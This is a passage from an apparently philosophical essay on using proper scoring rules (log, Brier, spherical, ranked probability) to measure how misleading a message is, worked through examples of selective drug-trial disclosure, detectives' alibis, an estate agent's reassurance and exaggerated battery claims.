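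An investigator has to decide which limits on the speaker to accept when identifying the best available message. An editor with a fixed page is in a different position from an advertiser who bought a small space to keep the bad news out. A press officer who has seen only the three successes cannot report the failures, so his best available message is silence, and the announcement has an added gap of 1.219 by either baseline. If the firm counts as the speaker, it could have given him the other files, and the added gap relative to the best available message is 1.512.

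### When silence is a sign

So far, silence has mostly left the doctor's beliefs unchanged. In practice, she may draw conclusions from it that depend on what she expects the firm to do. In each row of the next table, she starts with a belief of 0.5 and knows that the firm has run ten trials. The firm had three successes and seven failures, and it says nothing.

| What the doctor expects | Her credence after silence | Added gap compared with her prior | Added gap compared with full disclosure |
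|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.5 | 0 | 0.293 |
| An announcement if at least three trials succeeded | 0.031 | −0.189 | 0.104 |
| A warning if more than half the trials failed | 0.847 | 0.951 | 1.244 |

In the middle row, silence makes her a little too pessimistic, though more accurate than before. In the last row, she concludes that at least five trials succeeded, and the firm has misled her almost as badly as if it had announced the three successes to a doctor who took them at face value.

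The silence baseline fails here because it assigns silence an added gap of zero, whatever the doctor infers from it. Anything else the firm says that leaves her equally wrong also gets an added gap of zero. A press release about new packaging, with no warning in it, would take her to 0.847 too, so it would seem harmless compared with silence. To detect the problem, an investigator has to measure against the doctor's beliefs from before the time for a warning had passed.

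The philosophers who separate withholding from deception also accept that silence can sometimes count as a statement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person cannot lie by omission but can lie by silence if others have agreed to treat it as a statement. In *People v. Meza*, a 1987 California case, a prospective juror kept silent and did not raise his hand in response to questions. The court took this as a negative answer and found him guilty of perjury. *Lying and Omissions* (2018) similarly holds that not speaking may be lying when it can be interpreted as a communication, and adds that half-truths and other deceptive omissions can be just as misleading as outright lies.

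Carson goes further in his 2010 book *Lying and Deception*, arguing that withholding information can be deception if there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional obligation to provide it. His example is a tax adviser who knows of a legitimate exemption and does not tell her client, leaving him to believe that he cannot save any more tax. Mahon, reviewing the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, doubts that such an expectation is enough. The client's expectation does not imply that the adviser intended him to believe anything false.

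Mahon's doubt is about intention, which doesn't affect a measure based on accuracy. The measure depends on whether the client's credence changed. If he assumed that she would mention any exemption, her silence lowered his credence that one exists, and so misled him compared with his prior. If he thought she was only checking his arithmetic, her silence left him as ignorant as he was before, even if her professional duties required her to speak.

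Carson's list therefore combines two reasons for objecting to silence. If the client expects to be told something, silence affects his beliefs, so a prior baseline can detect the harm. An obligation he doesn't know about doesn't affect his beliefs, but it gives an investigator a reason to compare them with the beliefs full disclosure would have produced. Likewise, if the law requires the drug firm to publish every trial, its report of one success and two failures falls short of what it owed the doctor, and 0.161 measures the shortfall. If it owed her nothing, −0.132 is more relevant, because she knows more than if it had kept quiet.

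## Can two sound scoring rules disagree about whether a message misleads?

Two sound scoring rules cannot disagree when there are only two possibilities and the truth is the benchmark. The receiver's beliefs are then fully described by one number, her credence in the truth, and every strictly proper penalty falls as that number rises. By every such rule, the drug firm's announcement therefore improved the doctor's belief if the drug works and misled her if it does not.

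This agreement can break down when there is a third possibility, or when the benchmark is uncertain.

### Ruling out a falsehood

Suppose Tom committed a murder. The detective gives a credence of 1/4 to Tom's guilt, 1/2 to Dick's and 1/4 to Harry's. She then learns that Harry has a perfect alibi, which has no bearing on the other two. Her credences become 1/3 for Tom, 2/3 for Dick and 0 for Harry. This is an elimination, because one false possibility is ruled out and the remaining two keep the same ratio.

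| | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the alibi | 1.386 | 0.875 | 0.592 |
| After the alibi | 1.099 | 0.889 | 0.553 |

The alibi has helped her according to the log and spherical scores but misled her according to the Brier score, even though she has learned only that an innocent man is innocent.

The Brier penalty is the sum of the squared errors for each suspect. The alibi lowers her squared error about Tom from 0.563 to 0.444 and removes the 0.063 for Harry, but it raises her squared error about Dick from 0.25 to 0.444. The total rises because all her mistaken credence is now on Dick, and squaring penalizes one large error more than two smaller ones with the same sum. The log score does not depend on how she divides her credence among the innocent suspects. The spherical score does penalize concentrated error, but never enough for eliminating an innocent suspect to worsen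 the score.

The problem arises only when the truth initially seems fairly unlikely. When the detective suspects Dick and Harry equally, clearing Harry raises her Brier penalty only if her credence in Tom's guilt was below about 0.155.

Brian Knab and Miriam Schoenfield published an example in a 2015 blog post called *A Strange Thing about the Brier Score*. In their example too, somebody becomes more confident of the truth but gets a worse Brier score, because the rest of her credence has become more concentrated. They suggested that how credence is distributed among falsehoods should not matter.

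Lewis and Fallis, in *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism*, defend a narrower principle, which they first proposed in 2016. It requires any measure of accuracy to count ruling out a false hypothesis as an improvement. They appeal to scientific practice, where much progress consists of such eliminations and researchers rarely rule out every false hypothesis. Suppose there are eleven suspects, and the culprit, Tom, seems a third as likely to be guilty as each of the other ten. As the detective clears those ten one at a time, her Brier penalty climbs from 1.030 to 1.125, and it drops to 0 only when she clears the last of them. By the Brier score, every alibi except the last misleads her. Skyrms's test also implied that a detective who cleared ten suspects was misled, and avoiding such results was a large part of the case for measuring accuracy instead.

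### Is the Brier score wrong about the alibi?

A defender of the Brier score could say that sound evidence sometimes misleads. Five heads in a row from a fair coin will make a reasonable person suspect that the coin is biased. Lewis and Fallis answer that Harry's perfect alibi is different because he could not have had it if he were guilty, whereas five heads can turn up whether or not the coin is biased. The heads also favour a biased coin over a fair one, while the alibi is neutral between Tom and Dick.

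An investigator who uses the truth as her benchmark wants to know how the alibi actually changed the detective's accuracy. Under any strictly proper rule, the detective expects the alibi to lower her penalty, but it may not do so.

A more extreme case makes the Brier score's verdict look more plausible. Suppose the detective's credences for Tom, Dick and Harry go from (0.001, 0.4995, 0.4995) to (0.002, 0.998, 0). Her credence in the truth has risen by a thousandth, and she is now almost certain that an innocent man is guilty. Lewis and Fallis reply that both credences have roughly doubled, and that ratios are the right comparison because they show what the evidence contributed. They accept, for the sake of argument, that concentrating credence on one falsehood can reduce accuracy. A detective who moved from (1/7, 3/7, 3/7) to (1/7, 6/7, 0), for example, would certainly be worse off. But when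 evidence eliminates a suspect, credence in the truth also rises, and they hold that this gain always outweighs the harm from concentration. The philosopher Jeffrey Dunn disagrees. He thinks (1/4, 3/4, 0) is less accurate than (1/7, 3/7, 3/7).

Dunn's position is easier to defend for a measure of what a message does to its receiver than for a measure of evidence. If the detective arrests anyone she thinks is more than 60% likely to be guilty, then in the first example she would have arrested nobody before hearing the alibi, but she arrests Dick after hearing it. The alibi is sound evidence, but it leaves her with beliefs that serve her worse in this decision.

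An investigator who dislikes the Brier verdict can switch to the log score, but only to the version used so far, which depends only on the credence in the true possibility. Joyce uses another version, which scores each proposition separately and adds up the results, so it can also score credences that do not sum to 1. The penalty for a credence of *c* is −ln *c* if the proposition is true and −ln(1 − *c*) if it is false. This version passes the first alibi example, but when the first possibility is true, a move from (1/13, 6/13, 6/13) to (1/7, 6/7, 0) raises the total penalty from 3.80 to 3.89.

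Lewis and Fallis prove that the fault is general. It affects every continuous, strictly proper rule that adds up separate scores for each proposition and treats truth and falsehood symmetrically, so that a credence of 0.9 in a truth gets the same penalty as 0.1 in a falsehood. Under such a rule, a person with a credence of 0.5 in a proposition must expect a larger penalty from moving to 0 or 1. Credences of 1/2 in two falsehoods therefore get a smaller total penalty than a credence of 1 in one and 0 in the other, so a move from (0, 1/2, 1/2) to (0, 1, 0) raises the penalty when the first possibility is true. Because the rule is continuous, the same must happen when the first credence is slightly above zero, and the move is then an ordinary elimination. All the familiar rules have this problem when they are used to score propositions one by one and the results are added up.

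### Ratios or differences?

In *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, Park defends the Brier score by measuring the effect of evidence as the difference between the old and new credences, not their ratio. The alibi multiplied the detective's credences in Tom's guilt (the truth) and Dick's (a falsehood) by the same factor, 4/3. But it added 1/12 to the first and 1/6 to the second, so by Park's measure the falsehood gained more than the truth. Park proves that the Brier penalty never rises when the truth gains at least as many percentage points as every falsehood.

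The spherical score fails Park's test. Suppose credences move from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.75, 0.25, 0) and the first possibility is true. Credence in each of the first two possibilities rises by 0.05, yet the spherical penalty also rises, from 0.047 to 0.051. The log score, in the form that depends only on the credence in the true possibility, passes both Park's test and the test based on ratios.

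To show that ratios can give the wrong answer, Park describes a woman who holds a lottery ticket while another person draws a card from a shuffled pack. The organizers will cancel the lottery unless the card is a heart. In fact the card is a heart and the ticket will win. The ticket holder learns only that the card is not black, which doubles her credence in each remaining possibility. If the ticket had one chance in a hundred of winning once the lottery went ahead, her Brier penalty rises from 1.369 to 1.485. If it had an even chance, her penalty falls from 1.094 to 0.875. The penalty rises when the chance is below about 0.152 and falls when it is above. Park thinks that a good measure should be sensitive in this way to how much the true hypothesis claims.

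The example can also count against the Brier score. Suppose an investigator scores the same person only on whether the card is a heart, a diamond or black. Her credences go from (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) to (1/2, 1/2, 0), and her Brier penalty falls from 0.875 to 0.5. She has learned the same fact as before, but the Brier score would rate it as misleading if the investigator divided "heart" into a winning and a losing ticket and the chance of winning were small. Her log penalty falls by 0.693 however the investigator divides the possibilities.

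### When the starting probabilities are equal

Park also shows that, under every strictly proper rule that treats all the possibilities alike, an elimination is an improvement if the remaining possibilities had equal credences. Suppose the detective suspects Tom and Dick equally, and clearing Harry leaves her at 1/2 for each. Because the rule is strictly proper, her new beliefs have a lower expected penalty than her old ones, calculated with her new credences. Both her old and new beliefs give Tom and Dick equal credence, so the penalty for each set of beliefs is the same whichever of them is guilty. The expected penalties therefore equal the actual ones, so her actual penalty has fallen.

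Fallis and Lewis wrote that nothing in their signalling paper depended on the choice between the log and Brier scores. This is true of their examples, in which all the states start equally probable. It would not be true if half the females in their mating game were terrestrial and a quarter belonged to each of the other types. An amphibious female who sent signal A would then raise the male's probability for the truth from 1/4 to 1/3, and his probability that she was terrestrial from 1/2 to 2/3. These are the same numbers as in the detective example, so the signal would mislead the male by the Brier score but not by the log score. He would still choose the beach, and she would still gain 10 instead of 2, so whether she had deceived him would depend on the scoring rule. The same could happen with the firefly mimic's signal, which also works by ruling out possibilities.

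When the starting probabilities are equal, the two rules are sure to agree only if the signal rules out types without changing the ratios among the rest. A signal that moved the male from 1/3 for each type to 0.65 for terrestrial, 0.35 for amphibious and 0 for aquatic would rule out aquatic but also change the ratio of terrestrial to amphibious. If the female was amphibious, his log penalty would fall from 1.099 to 1.050, while his Brier penalty would rise from 0.667 to 0.845.

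### A reassurance that goes too far

Even with two possibilities, rules can disagree when the benchmark lies between 0 and 1. Suppose all the evidence supports a 2% risk that a house will flood, but a buyer thinks the risk is 15%. The estate agent tells her, truthfully, that the river has never reached the street, but doesn't mention that recent building upstream has raised the water level. Her credence drops to 0.001%.

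| | Before (15%) | After (0.001%) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance from 2% | 0.0169 | 0.0004 |
| Spherical gap | 0.0116 | 0.0002 |
| Log gap, or KL divergence from the benchmark to the buyer | 0.099 | 0.132 |
| KL divergence in the reverse direction | 0.181 | 0.020 |

The agent has brought her beliefs much closer to the evidence if we measure by squared distance, which is half the Brier gap, but he has misled her if we measure by the log gap, KL(p||q). The reversed divergence, KL(q||p), falls, as it did for the hostile newspaper article about the drug.

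If the house floods, the agent's remark raises her log penalty by 9.62, from 1.90 to 11.51. If it does not flood, the remark lowers her penalty by 0.163, to almost nothing. The chance of a flood is 2%, so the expected increase is 0.192 and the expected decrease is 0.159.

The result under the log rule depends on exactly how low her credence falls. If it had stopped at 0.01%, the log gap would have been 0.086, and by that rule the agent would have helped her. The two rules disagree once her credence falls below about 0.005%. An investigator who asks people how likely they think a flood is will have trouble telling one chance in 10,000 from one in 100,000.

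The two scores can disagree without such tiny numbers. By the log score, the drug firm's announcement misleads the doctor if the benchmark is below 0.723 and helps her if it is above. By the Brier score, the dividing line is 0.694, halfway between her old credence and her new one. If the ten trials had supported a credence of 0.71, the announcement would have misled her by the log score and helped her by the Brier score.

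### A rule as an average over decisions

Schervish's theorem explains why the two rules disagree. It matches each proper rule for a yes-or-no question to a weighting of decision thresholds. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein 2017) introduces the theorem with the example of Alice, who is deciding whether to take an umbrella. If she takes it, she loses 1 if it rains and 2 if it stays dry. If she leaves it, she loses 4 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. She loses at least 1 in the rain whatever she does, so leaving the umbrella adds 3 to her loss if it rains, and taking it adds 2 if it stays dry. She should therefore take the umbrella when her credence in rain is above 2/5. Only the threshold, 2/5, and the stakes, which are the sum of the two extra losses, matter for scoring her credence.

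A rule based on this decision alone would be proper but not strictly proper, because a credence of 0.41 leads Alice to the same choice as 0.99. But she usually doesn't know in advance which decisions she will face. She can average over them, giving each threshold *t* a weight *m*(*t*) that reflects how likely she is to face it and how much would be at stake. If her credence in a proposition is *q*, her penalty is

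- ∫ (1 − t) m(t) dt, taken from q to 1, if the proposition is true
- ∫ t m(t) dt, taken from 0 to q, if it is false

The first integral covers decisions where she should have acted but did not, and the second covers decisions where she acted but should not have. The resulting rule is strictly proper if the weights are positive almost everywhere.

The weight at threshold t is constant for the Brier score, 1/(t(1 − t)) for the log score and 1/(2t² − 2t + 1)^(3/2) for the spherical score. The next table compares the weights, scaled so that each equals 1 at t = 0.5.

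| Threshold | Brier | Log | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.48 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 25 | 0.36 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 2,500 | 0.35 |

The two penalties can be combined into a formula for the remaining gap. If the benchmark is *p*, the receiver goes wrong only at thresholds between *p* and *q*, and the gap is

∫ |t − p| m(t) dt, taken between p and q

For the buyer, each threshold corresponds to the price of an insurance policy. Suppose a policy pays $100,000 if the house floods, so that at a 2% risk it is worth $2,000 on average. Before talking to the agent, she would have paid up to $15,000 for it, and afterwards she would pay no more than $1. The agent has saved her from overpaying by as much as $13,000, but now she will turn down policies worth up to $1,999 more than they cost. The Brier score counts every price equally, and by that measure her average loss is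 about 42 times smaller than before.

The log score gives far more weight to very cheap policies. Those costing less than $100 account for more than two-thirds of her log gap of 0.132. Without the policies under about $5, the gap would be 0.099, the same as before she met the agent. The agent's bad result under the log score therefore depends on how she would respond to an offer of $100,000 of flood cover for less than about $5.

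The formula also shows that, for a yes-or-no question, the choice of rule can affect whether a message counts as misleading only if the message moves the receiver past the benchmark. If it moves her towards the benchmark without passing it, she stops making some mistakes and makes no new ones, so the gap shrinks under every strictly proper rule. If it moves her directly away, as the drug firm's announcement moved the doctor, the gap grows under every such rule. If it moves her past the benchmark, as the agent's message did, she exchanges one set of mistakes for another, and the message is misleading under some choices of weights and helpful under others.

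If the baseline is the best message available, the choice of scoring rule can also change which message that is. In an example from Levinstein, Alice gives her team an even chance of winning tonight. She could find out who is pitching, which would move her to 0.75 or 0.25, or try a source that has a 20% chance of telling her the result and otherwise tells her nothing. Learning the pitcher gives her a lower expected Brier penalty than trying the other source (0.375 against 0.4) but a higher expected log penalty (0.562 against 0.555). If a friend could offer her only one of these, the two scores would disagree about which was better. Some comparisons hold under every rule, however. A properly conducted poll of 5,000 voters is expected to be more helpful than a similar poll of 50, whatever decisions Alice has to make.

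### Choosing a rule

Douven, in *Scoring in Context*, illustrates the main argument for the log score with a university election. Frank gives credences of 0.3 to Ashley, 0.3 to Bertrand and 0.4 to Charlotte. David gives them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. Charlotte wins. Both men have a log penalty of 0.916, but Frank's Brier penalty is 0.54 and David's is 0.62. A rumour that gave Frank David's credences would therefore have misled him by the Brier score and made no difference by the log score. Supporters of the log score ask why anyone should care how a person divides his credence between two losing candidates. With more than two possibilities, the log score is the only strictly proper rule that ignores that division. Bickel, one of these supporters, also stresses that a higher credence in the truth always means a lower log penalty, whereas the Brier penalty can rise even as credence in the truth rises.

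These reasons are good if the only aim is to measure support for the truth, but weaker if the receiver might act on one of the falsehoods. A lecturer is more likely to start trying to win Bertrand's favor if he is 50% confident that Bertrand will win than if he is 30% confident.

The economist Reinhard Selten prefers the Brier score, partly because he thinks the log score is too sensitive to small differences in some cases and not sensitive enough in others. If a second reassurance took the house buyer from 0.001% to 0.0000001%, her log gap would grow by 0.184, more than the whole gap she started with, but she would probably not do anything differently. If one buyer in a group had a credence of exactly zero, the group's average log gap would be infinite, however well informed the others were. The Brier score is bounded, so this cannot happen with it.

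Selten also proved that the Brier score is the only rule, up to a change of scale, that satisfies four axioms. The first two require that the score stay the same when the hypotheses are reordered and when a hypothesis with zero probability is added. The third requires the rule to be strictly proper. The fourth requires that when an investigator scores one set of probabilities against another, the result is the same whichever set she treats as correct.

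The fourth axiom is hard to justify for measuring how misleading a message is, because the benchmark and the receiver's beliefs have different roles. A buyer who believes 0.001% when the evidence supports 2% is ignoring a real danger. A buyer who believes 2% when the evidence supports 0.001% is worrying about a very remote one. The log score gives the first buyer a gap of 0.132 and the second a gap of 0.020, while the Brier score gives them equal gaps. Someone who thinks the first mistake is worse has a reason to reject the axiom, and therefore Selten's proof that only the Brier score is acceptable.

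Douven argues that the two sides have relied on different examples, and that what makes a rule attractive in one example often does not apply in others. His own case for choosing a rule by context depends on whether some false hypotheses are closer to the truth than others. Levinstein, who had earlier defended the log score, reaches a similar conclusion by considering decisions. He holds that any proper rule could be right for someone, and that a person may need different rules for different propositions. For rain he suggests something like the spherical score, because choices about umbrellas and picnics usually depend on whether rain is more likely than not. For a house fire he suggests something closer to the log score, because a 1% risk and a 0.01% risk call for very different insurance. The log score is still not a perfect fit for fires, because it distinguishes between one chance in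 a million and one in ten million, which are equivalent for practical purposes.

Levinstein writes about how a person should value her own credences, but his approach also suits a measure of misleadingness, provided that the decisions are the receiver's. It can be abused, however, because the estate agent would prefer the Brier score and the buyer's lawyer the log score, and each could describe a set of decisions that supports the choice. An investigator can guard against this by fixing the weights before she sees the results and by checking whether the message moved the receiver past the benchmark. If it did not, the choice of strictly proper rule cannot change the verdict on a yes-or-no question.

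Sometimes the investigator knows which decision the receiver will face. Suppose only one insurer covers the buyer's street, and it charges $3,000 for the $100,000 policy. Without the agent's remark, she would have paid that for a policy worth $2,000, so the remark saved her $1,000 on average. If the insurer charges $1,500 instead, the remark leads her to turn down a policy she should have bought, which costs her $500.

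## Are errors close to the truth less misleading?

The usual scoring rules treat all false possibilities alike. That suits a murder case, where no innocent suspect is closer than another to being the culprit, but not questions whose answers have an order. Suppose a used laptop's battery lasts 4 hours, and a buyer knows only that it lasts 4, 8 or 12 hours. One advertisement leaves her with credences of (0.4, 0.6, 0) in the three possibilities, and another leaves her with (0.4, 0, 0.6). The false answer she favors after the second advertisement is twice as far from the truth, but in both cases her log penalty is 0.916 and her Brier penalty is 0.72.

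Douven makes the same point by reusing the credences from his university election example for exam grades. David's credences that a student will get an A, a B or a C are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and Frank's are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The student gets a C. David seems closer to the truth because he gave less credence to an A, but the log and Brier scores are the same as in the election example.

### The ranked probability score

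One rule that takes order into account is the ranked probability score. It compares cumulative probabilities, which are the receiver's credences that the outcome is no higher than each point on the scale. Number the outcomes from 1 to *n*. Let Qₖ be her credence that the outcome is at most *k*, and let Vₖ be 1 if that is true and 0 if it is not. Her penalty is

Σ (Vₖ − Qₖ)², summed from k = 1 to n − 1

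For the laptop, the two propositions are that the battery lasts at most 4 hours and that it lasts at most 8. Both are true. After the first advertisement, the buyer's credences in them are 0.4 and 1, so her penalty is 0.6² + 0² = 0.36. After the second, both credences are 0.4, so her penalty is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72. In the exam example, David's penalty is 0.37 and Frank's is 0.45.

By this score, a message can mislead even though it makes the truth more probable. If the buyer moved from (0.4, 0.6, 0) to (0.45, 0, 0.55), her log and Brier penalties would both fall, but her ranked probability penalty would rise from 0.36 to 0.605.

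The score is strictly proper, because each term is the squared error on a single yes-or-no proposition and the cumulative credences together determine all the others. When the benchmark is uncertain, the remaining gap is Σ (Pₖ − Qₖ)², where Pₖ is the benchmark's cumulative probability. However, the score only makes sense when the possible answers have a natural order. Murder suspects have none, so listing them alphabetically or by height would give different and equally meaningless penalties.

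A more obvious repair would be to keep the Brier score and multiply each squared error by that outcome's distance from the truth. Douven proves that any such rule is improper. In his example, David expects a penalty of 0.123 if he reports his own credences in the three grades, but only 0.118 if he reports (0.146, 0.548, 0.306). If he adopted those credences and repeated the calculation, he would want to change them again. After 442 rounds he would settle at (0.083, 0.833, 0.083) without having learned anything about the student. This happens because the weights depend on which outcome is true, whereas the ranked probability score gives each "at most" proposition the same weight whatever the truth is.

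### Oddie's argument

In *What Accuracy Could Not Be*, Oddie argues that a wide class of proper scores cannot reflect closeness to the truth. His example is tomorrow's weather, which may be hot or cold and rainy or dry. If it will be hot and rainy, a forecast of "hot and dry" contains one mistake and "cold and dry" contains two.

Scoring every proposition equally misses this difference. The four possibilities combine into fifteen propositions, such as "it will be hot" or "it will be hot if and only if it rains". Someone certain of hot and dry weather is wrong about eight of them, and so is someone certain of cold and dry weather. To rank the first person higher, an investigator has to give some propositions more weight. If only "hot" and "rainy" count, the first person is wrong about one and the second about both.

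Oddie objects that no choice of weights works in every case. He relies on a principle he calls Proximity. According to this principle, a person who has spread her credence over several possibilities does not become less accurate if she moves all of it to the one closest to the truth.

His proof also assumes that the total penalty is a weighted sum of penalties for single propositions. Each penalty depends only on the credence and whether the proposition is true, treats truth and falsehood symmetrically, and ranges from 0 to 1. Propositions in matching positions, such as "hot" and "rainy", get equal weights.

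Let *h* be the penalty for a credence of 1/2. Jumping from there to certainty has an expected penalty of 1/2, which under a strictly proper rule must be worse than staying put, so *h* is less than 1/2. (Oddie shows that this also holds under a slightly weaker form of propriety.)

Suppose a listener gives half her credence to hot and dry weather and half to cold and rainy. These are equally close to the truth, so by Proximity she can become certain of hot and dry weather without becoming less accurate. But her penalty on "hot" falls from *h* to 0, while her penalty on "rainy" rises from *h* to 1. Since 2*h* is less than 1, her total penalty goes up. The total also goes up for propositions that pick out or exclude a single possibility. Satisfying Proximity here requires giving all those propositions no weight, so only "hot if and only if rainy" and its negation can count towards her score.

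But then another case violates the principle. Suppose the listener is divided equally between hot and dry weather and cold and dry weather. Hot and dry is closer to the truth, so moving all her credence there should not raise her penalty. But her credence in "hot if and only if rainy", which is true, falls from 1/2 to 0, and her penalty on it rises from *h* to 1, so no choice of weights satisfies the principle.

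Oddie proves a similar result for weights that depend on which possibility is true, using a slightly stronger version of Proximity. Removing the upper limit on penalties doesn't help either, because certainty in a near falsehood and certainty in a distant one can then both get an infinite penalty. He leaves open whether a rule that is not a weighted sum could avoid the problem, but he doubts it.

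### Should certainty in a near miss count as an improvement?

Dunn (2018), in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, accepts the proof and rejects Proximity. He recommends weighted scores of the kind Oddie considers:

Σ λ(X) s(X)

Here *s*(X) is any strictly proper penalty for the receiver's credence in proposition X, and λ(X) is the weight given to X, which depends on the interests of the receiver or investigator. The ranked probability score has this form. It uses squared errors and weights the "at most" propositions equally.

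Dunn argues against Proximity that closeness to the truth is only one part of accuracy. The listener who becomes certain of hot and dry weather puts all her credence in one falsehood, whereas before she was hedging. Dunn holds that good credences are high for truths and low for each falsehood, so hedging does better on the second criterion.

A defender of the log score would not accept that the spread of credence over falsehoods matters. Schoenfield (2022), in *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, gives a more practical reason to care about it. Suppose a person may have to bet on either of two falsehoods, at odds nobody can predict. A credence of *x* in a falsehood costs her x²/2 on average. Credences of 1/2 in each cost her 0.25 in total, while certainty in one of them costs her 0.5.

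Schoenfield replaces Proximity with weaker principles that proper scores can satisfy. Suppose two people have the same credences on a numerical scale, except that their credences in two outcomes on the same side of the truth are swapped. The person with more credence in the outcome nearer the truth must then count as more accurate. Weighted scores built on the "at most" propositions meet this condition whenever the penalty for each proposition is symmetric and grows with the error. The two laptop advertisements are an example.

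The restriction to one side of the truth matters. Suppose a battery lasts 8 hours, and a buyer who thinks it could last 4, 8, 12 or 16 hours has a credence of 0.8 in 4 hours and 0.2 in 16 hours. A message that made her certain of 4 hours would reduce the average distance of her credence from the truth. But her ranked probability penalty would rise from 0.72 to 1, because all her error would now be on the same side.

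The reply therefore refutes the claim that proper scores cannot value closeness, but only by giving up the idea that beliefs closer to the truth always score better. That concession seems right for measuring how misleading a message is. If an investigator penalized the buyer by her average distance from the truth, the rule would satisfy Proximity but would be improper. If the evidence supported credences of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) in 4, 8 and 12 hours, a buyer with exactly those credences would have an expected penalty of 0.9 steps, while a buyer certain of 8 hours would have an expected penalty of only 0.7.

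An investigator who knows the benchmark can instead add up the absolute differences between the cumulative probabilities, Σ |Pₖ − Qₖ|. The sum is the average distance credence would have to move along the scale to turn the receiver's beliefs into the benchmark, and it is zero when they match. Like plain subtraction in the drug example, it takes distance into account but cannot be estimated by scoring receivers against outcomes.

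Weighted scores can also miss errors if some weights are zero. Suppose the evidence says that tomorrow will be either hot and rainy or cold and dry, with equal probability, and a listener thinks it will be either hot and dry or cold and rainy. She has the right credence of 1/2 in "hot" and in "rainy", so a score based only on those two propositions misses her error. Dunn suggests giving the less important propositions a very small weight instead of none, which keeps the scoring rule strictly proper.

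### Closeness and elimination

Dunn also uses closeness to the truth to explain why ruling out a falsehood can leave someone less accurate. His example has three true propositions, which could be that a drug works, is safe and is cheap. A doctor gives a probability of 0.8 to the possibility that the drug is safe and cheap but does not work, and 0.19 to the possibility that it works but is neither safe nor cheap. She then learns that it works.

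Her credence in the whole truth rises from 0.003 to about 0.015, so her log score improves. But ruling out a mostly true possibility has left nearly all her credence on one that is mostly false, so her credences that the drug is safe and that it is cheap both fall from about 0.8 to 0.03. If the three propositions have equal weight, her total squared error rises from 0.72 to 1.88.

If the drug were in fact safe but expensive, the same news would improve her beliefs, lowering her total squared error from 1.33 to 0.94. The ordinary Brier score, applied to the full list of possibilities, rises by the same amount in both cases, so it cannot distinguish between them.

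The laptop example shows how this affects the detective's numbers. Suppose the buyer gives probability 1/4 to the true battery life of 4 hours, 1/2 to 8 hours and 1/4 to 12, and then learns that it is not 12. Her ranked probability penalty falls from 0.625 to 0.444 because she has ruled out the more distant error, although her Brier penalty rises. If she had instead given 1/4 to 8 hours and 1/2 to 12, and learned that the battery life is not 8 hours, her ranked probability penalty would have risen from 0.813 to 0.889, because most of the credence she had in 8 hours would have moved to 12, further from the truth.

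This explanation is persuasive when some false possibilities are closer to the truth than others. It doesn't apply to Tom, Dick and Harry, because no innocent suspect is closer to being guilty than another. Dunn recognizes this and relies instead on his other argument, that too much credence in a single falsehood is bad in itself. He adds that proper scores differ over how much is too much, but he doesn't choose between them, so the dispute over elimination remains unresolved for unordered suspects.

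### Small and large exaggerations

Sobel notes that his definitions treat all false states alike, which suits receivers who gain only if their action exactly matches the state. Where states have an order, or the receiver wants to get as near as possible, he suggests defining deception by how far beliefs are from the truth. Beliefs divided equally between one step below the truth and one step above would then be closer to it than beliefs divided equally between two steps below and two above. The ranked probability score also penalizes the first set of beliefs less, at 0.5 compared with 1.

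The suggestion changes how an investigator judges a seller who exaggerates. Suppose the buyer starts with a credence of 1/3 in each battery life (4, 8 or 12 hours) and half-trusts the seller of the 4-hour laptop. If he claims 8 hours, she rules out 12, because sellers do not understate battery life, and leans towards believing him. If he claims 12, she thinks he is either telling the truth or hiding a 4-hour battery.

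| The seller's claim | Her credences in 4, 8 and 12 hours | Log | Brier | Ranked probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1.099 | 0.667 | 0.556 |
| 8 hours | (0.4, 0.6, 0) | 0.916 | 0.720 | 0.360 |
| 12 hours | (0.4, 0, 0.6) | 0.916 | 0.720 | 0.720 |

Compared with silence, both exaggerations help her under the log score and mislead her under the Brier score. Under the ranked probability score, the small one helps and the large one misleads. Compared with an honest claim of 4 hours that she believed, both mislead her under all three rules, but the larger one is worse only under the ranked probability score. If she believed the seller completely, her ranked probability penalty would be 1 after the small exaggeration and 2 after the large one, while her Brier penalty would be 2 after either.

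### Who decides what is close?

The ranked probability score adds together the errors that matter to different buyers. A buyer who needs 6 hours of battery life cares whether the battery lasts more than 4, and the two exaggerations mislead her equally. A buyer who needs 10 hours cares whether it lasts more than 8, and only the claim of 12 misleads her. An investigator who weights the two propositions equally assumes that both needs matter equally.

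The spacing of the scale is also a choice. If the possible battery lives were 4, 5 and 12 hours, the score would treat the step from 4 to 5 as equal to the step from 5 to 12, unless the investigator weighted each step by its length. The length of a step is also open to dispute. In *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence*, Mărginean (2026) considers someone who received 8 dollars. Guesses of 4 and 16 dollars are both off by a factor of two, but one is off by 4 dollars and the other by 8. In another example, a house contains 90 human legs and everyone there has two, and he judges 94 a much better guess than 91. The paper also defends combining credences with closeness by giving up Proximity.

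Scores can also misrepresent an agreed order. Suppose a score covers beliefs about every unbroken range, such as "between 5 and 8 planets", and gives each range equal weight. Schoenfield shows that outcomes near the middle of the scale then count for more, because they fall within more ranges. With four outcomes there are ten ranges. If the first outcome is true, someone certain of the third is wrong about six ranges, the same number as someone certain of the fourth, even though the third is closer to the truth.

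Closeness to the truth can also differ between receivers of the same message, because it depends on their purposes. In an example from Schoenfield, a host is expecting guests. Suppose fifteen will come. If she is putting out chairs, a message that leads her to expect fourteen is less misleading than one that leads her to expect thirteen. If she is planning a game for pairs, thirteen is closer, because she will know that somebody will be left without a partner. When two hosts receive the same message and only one of them is planning the game, an investigator has to score them separately or decide whose purpose counts for more.

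## Which propositions should be scored?

Females of the firefly genus *Photuris* copy the mating flashes of other species and eat the males that answer. *Firefly Femmes Fatales* (El-Hani, Queiroz and Stjernfelt, 2009) uses them as a case study in deception. Whether the flash makes the male's beliefs less accurate depends on which of his beliefs an investigator scores, even though biologists readily call the flash deceptive.

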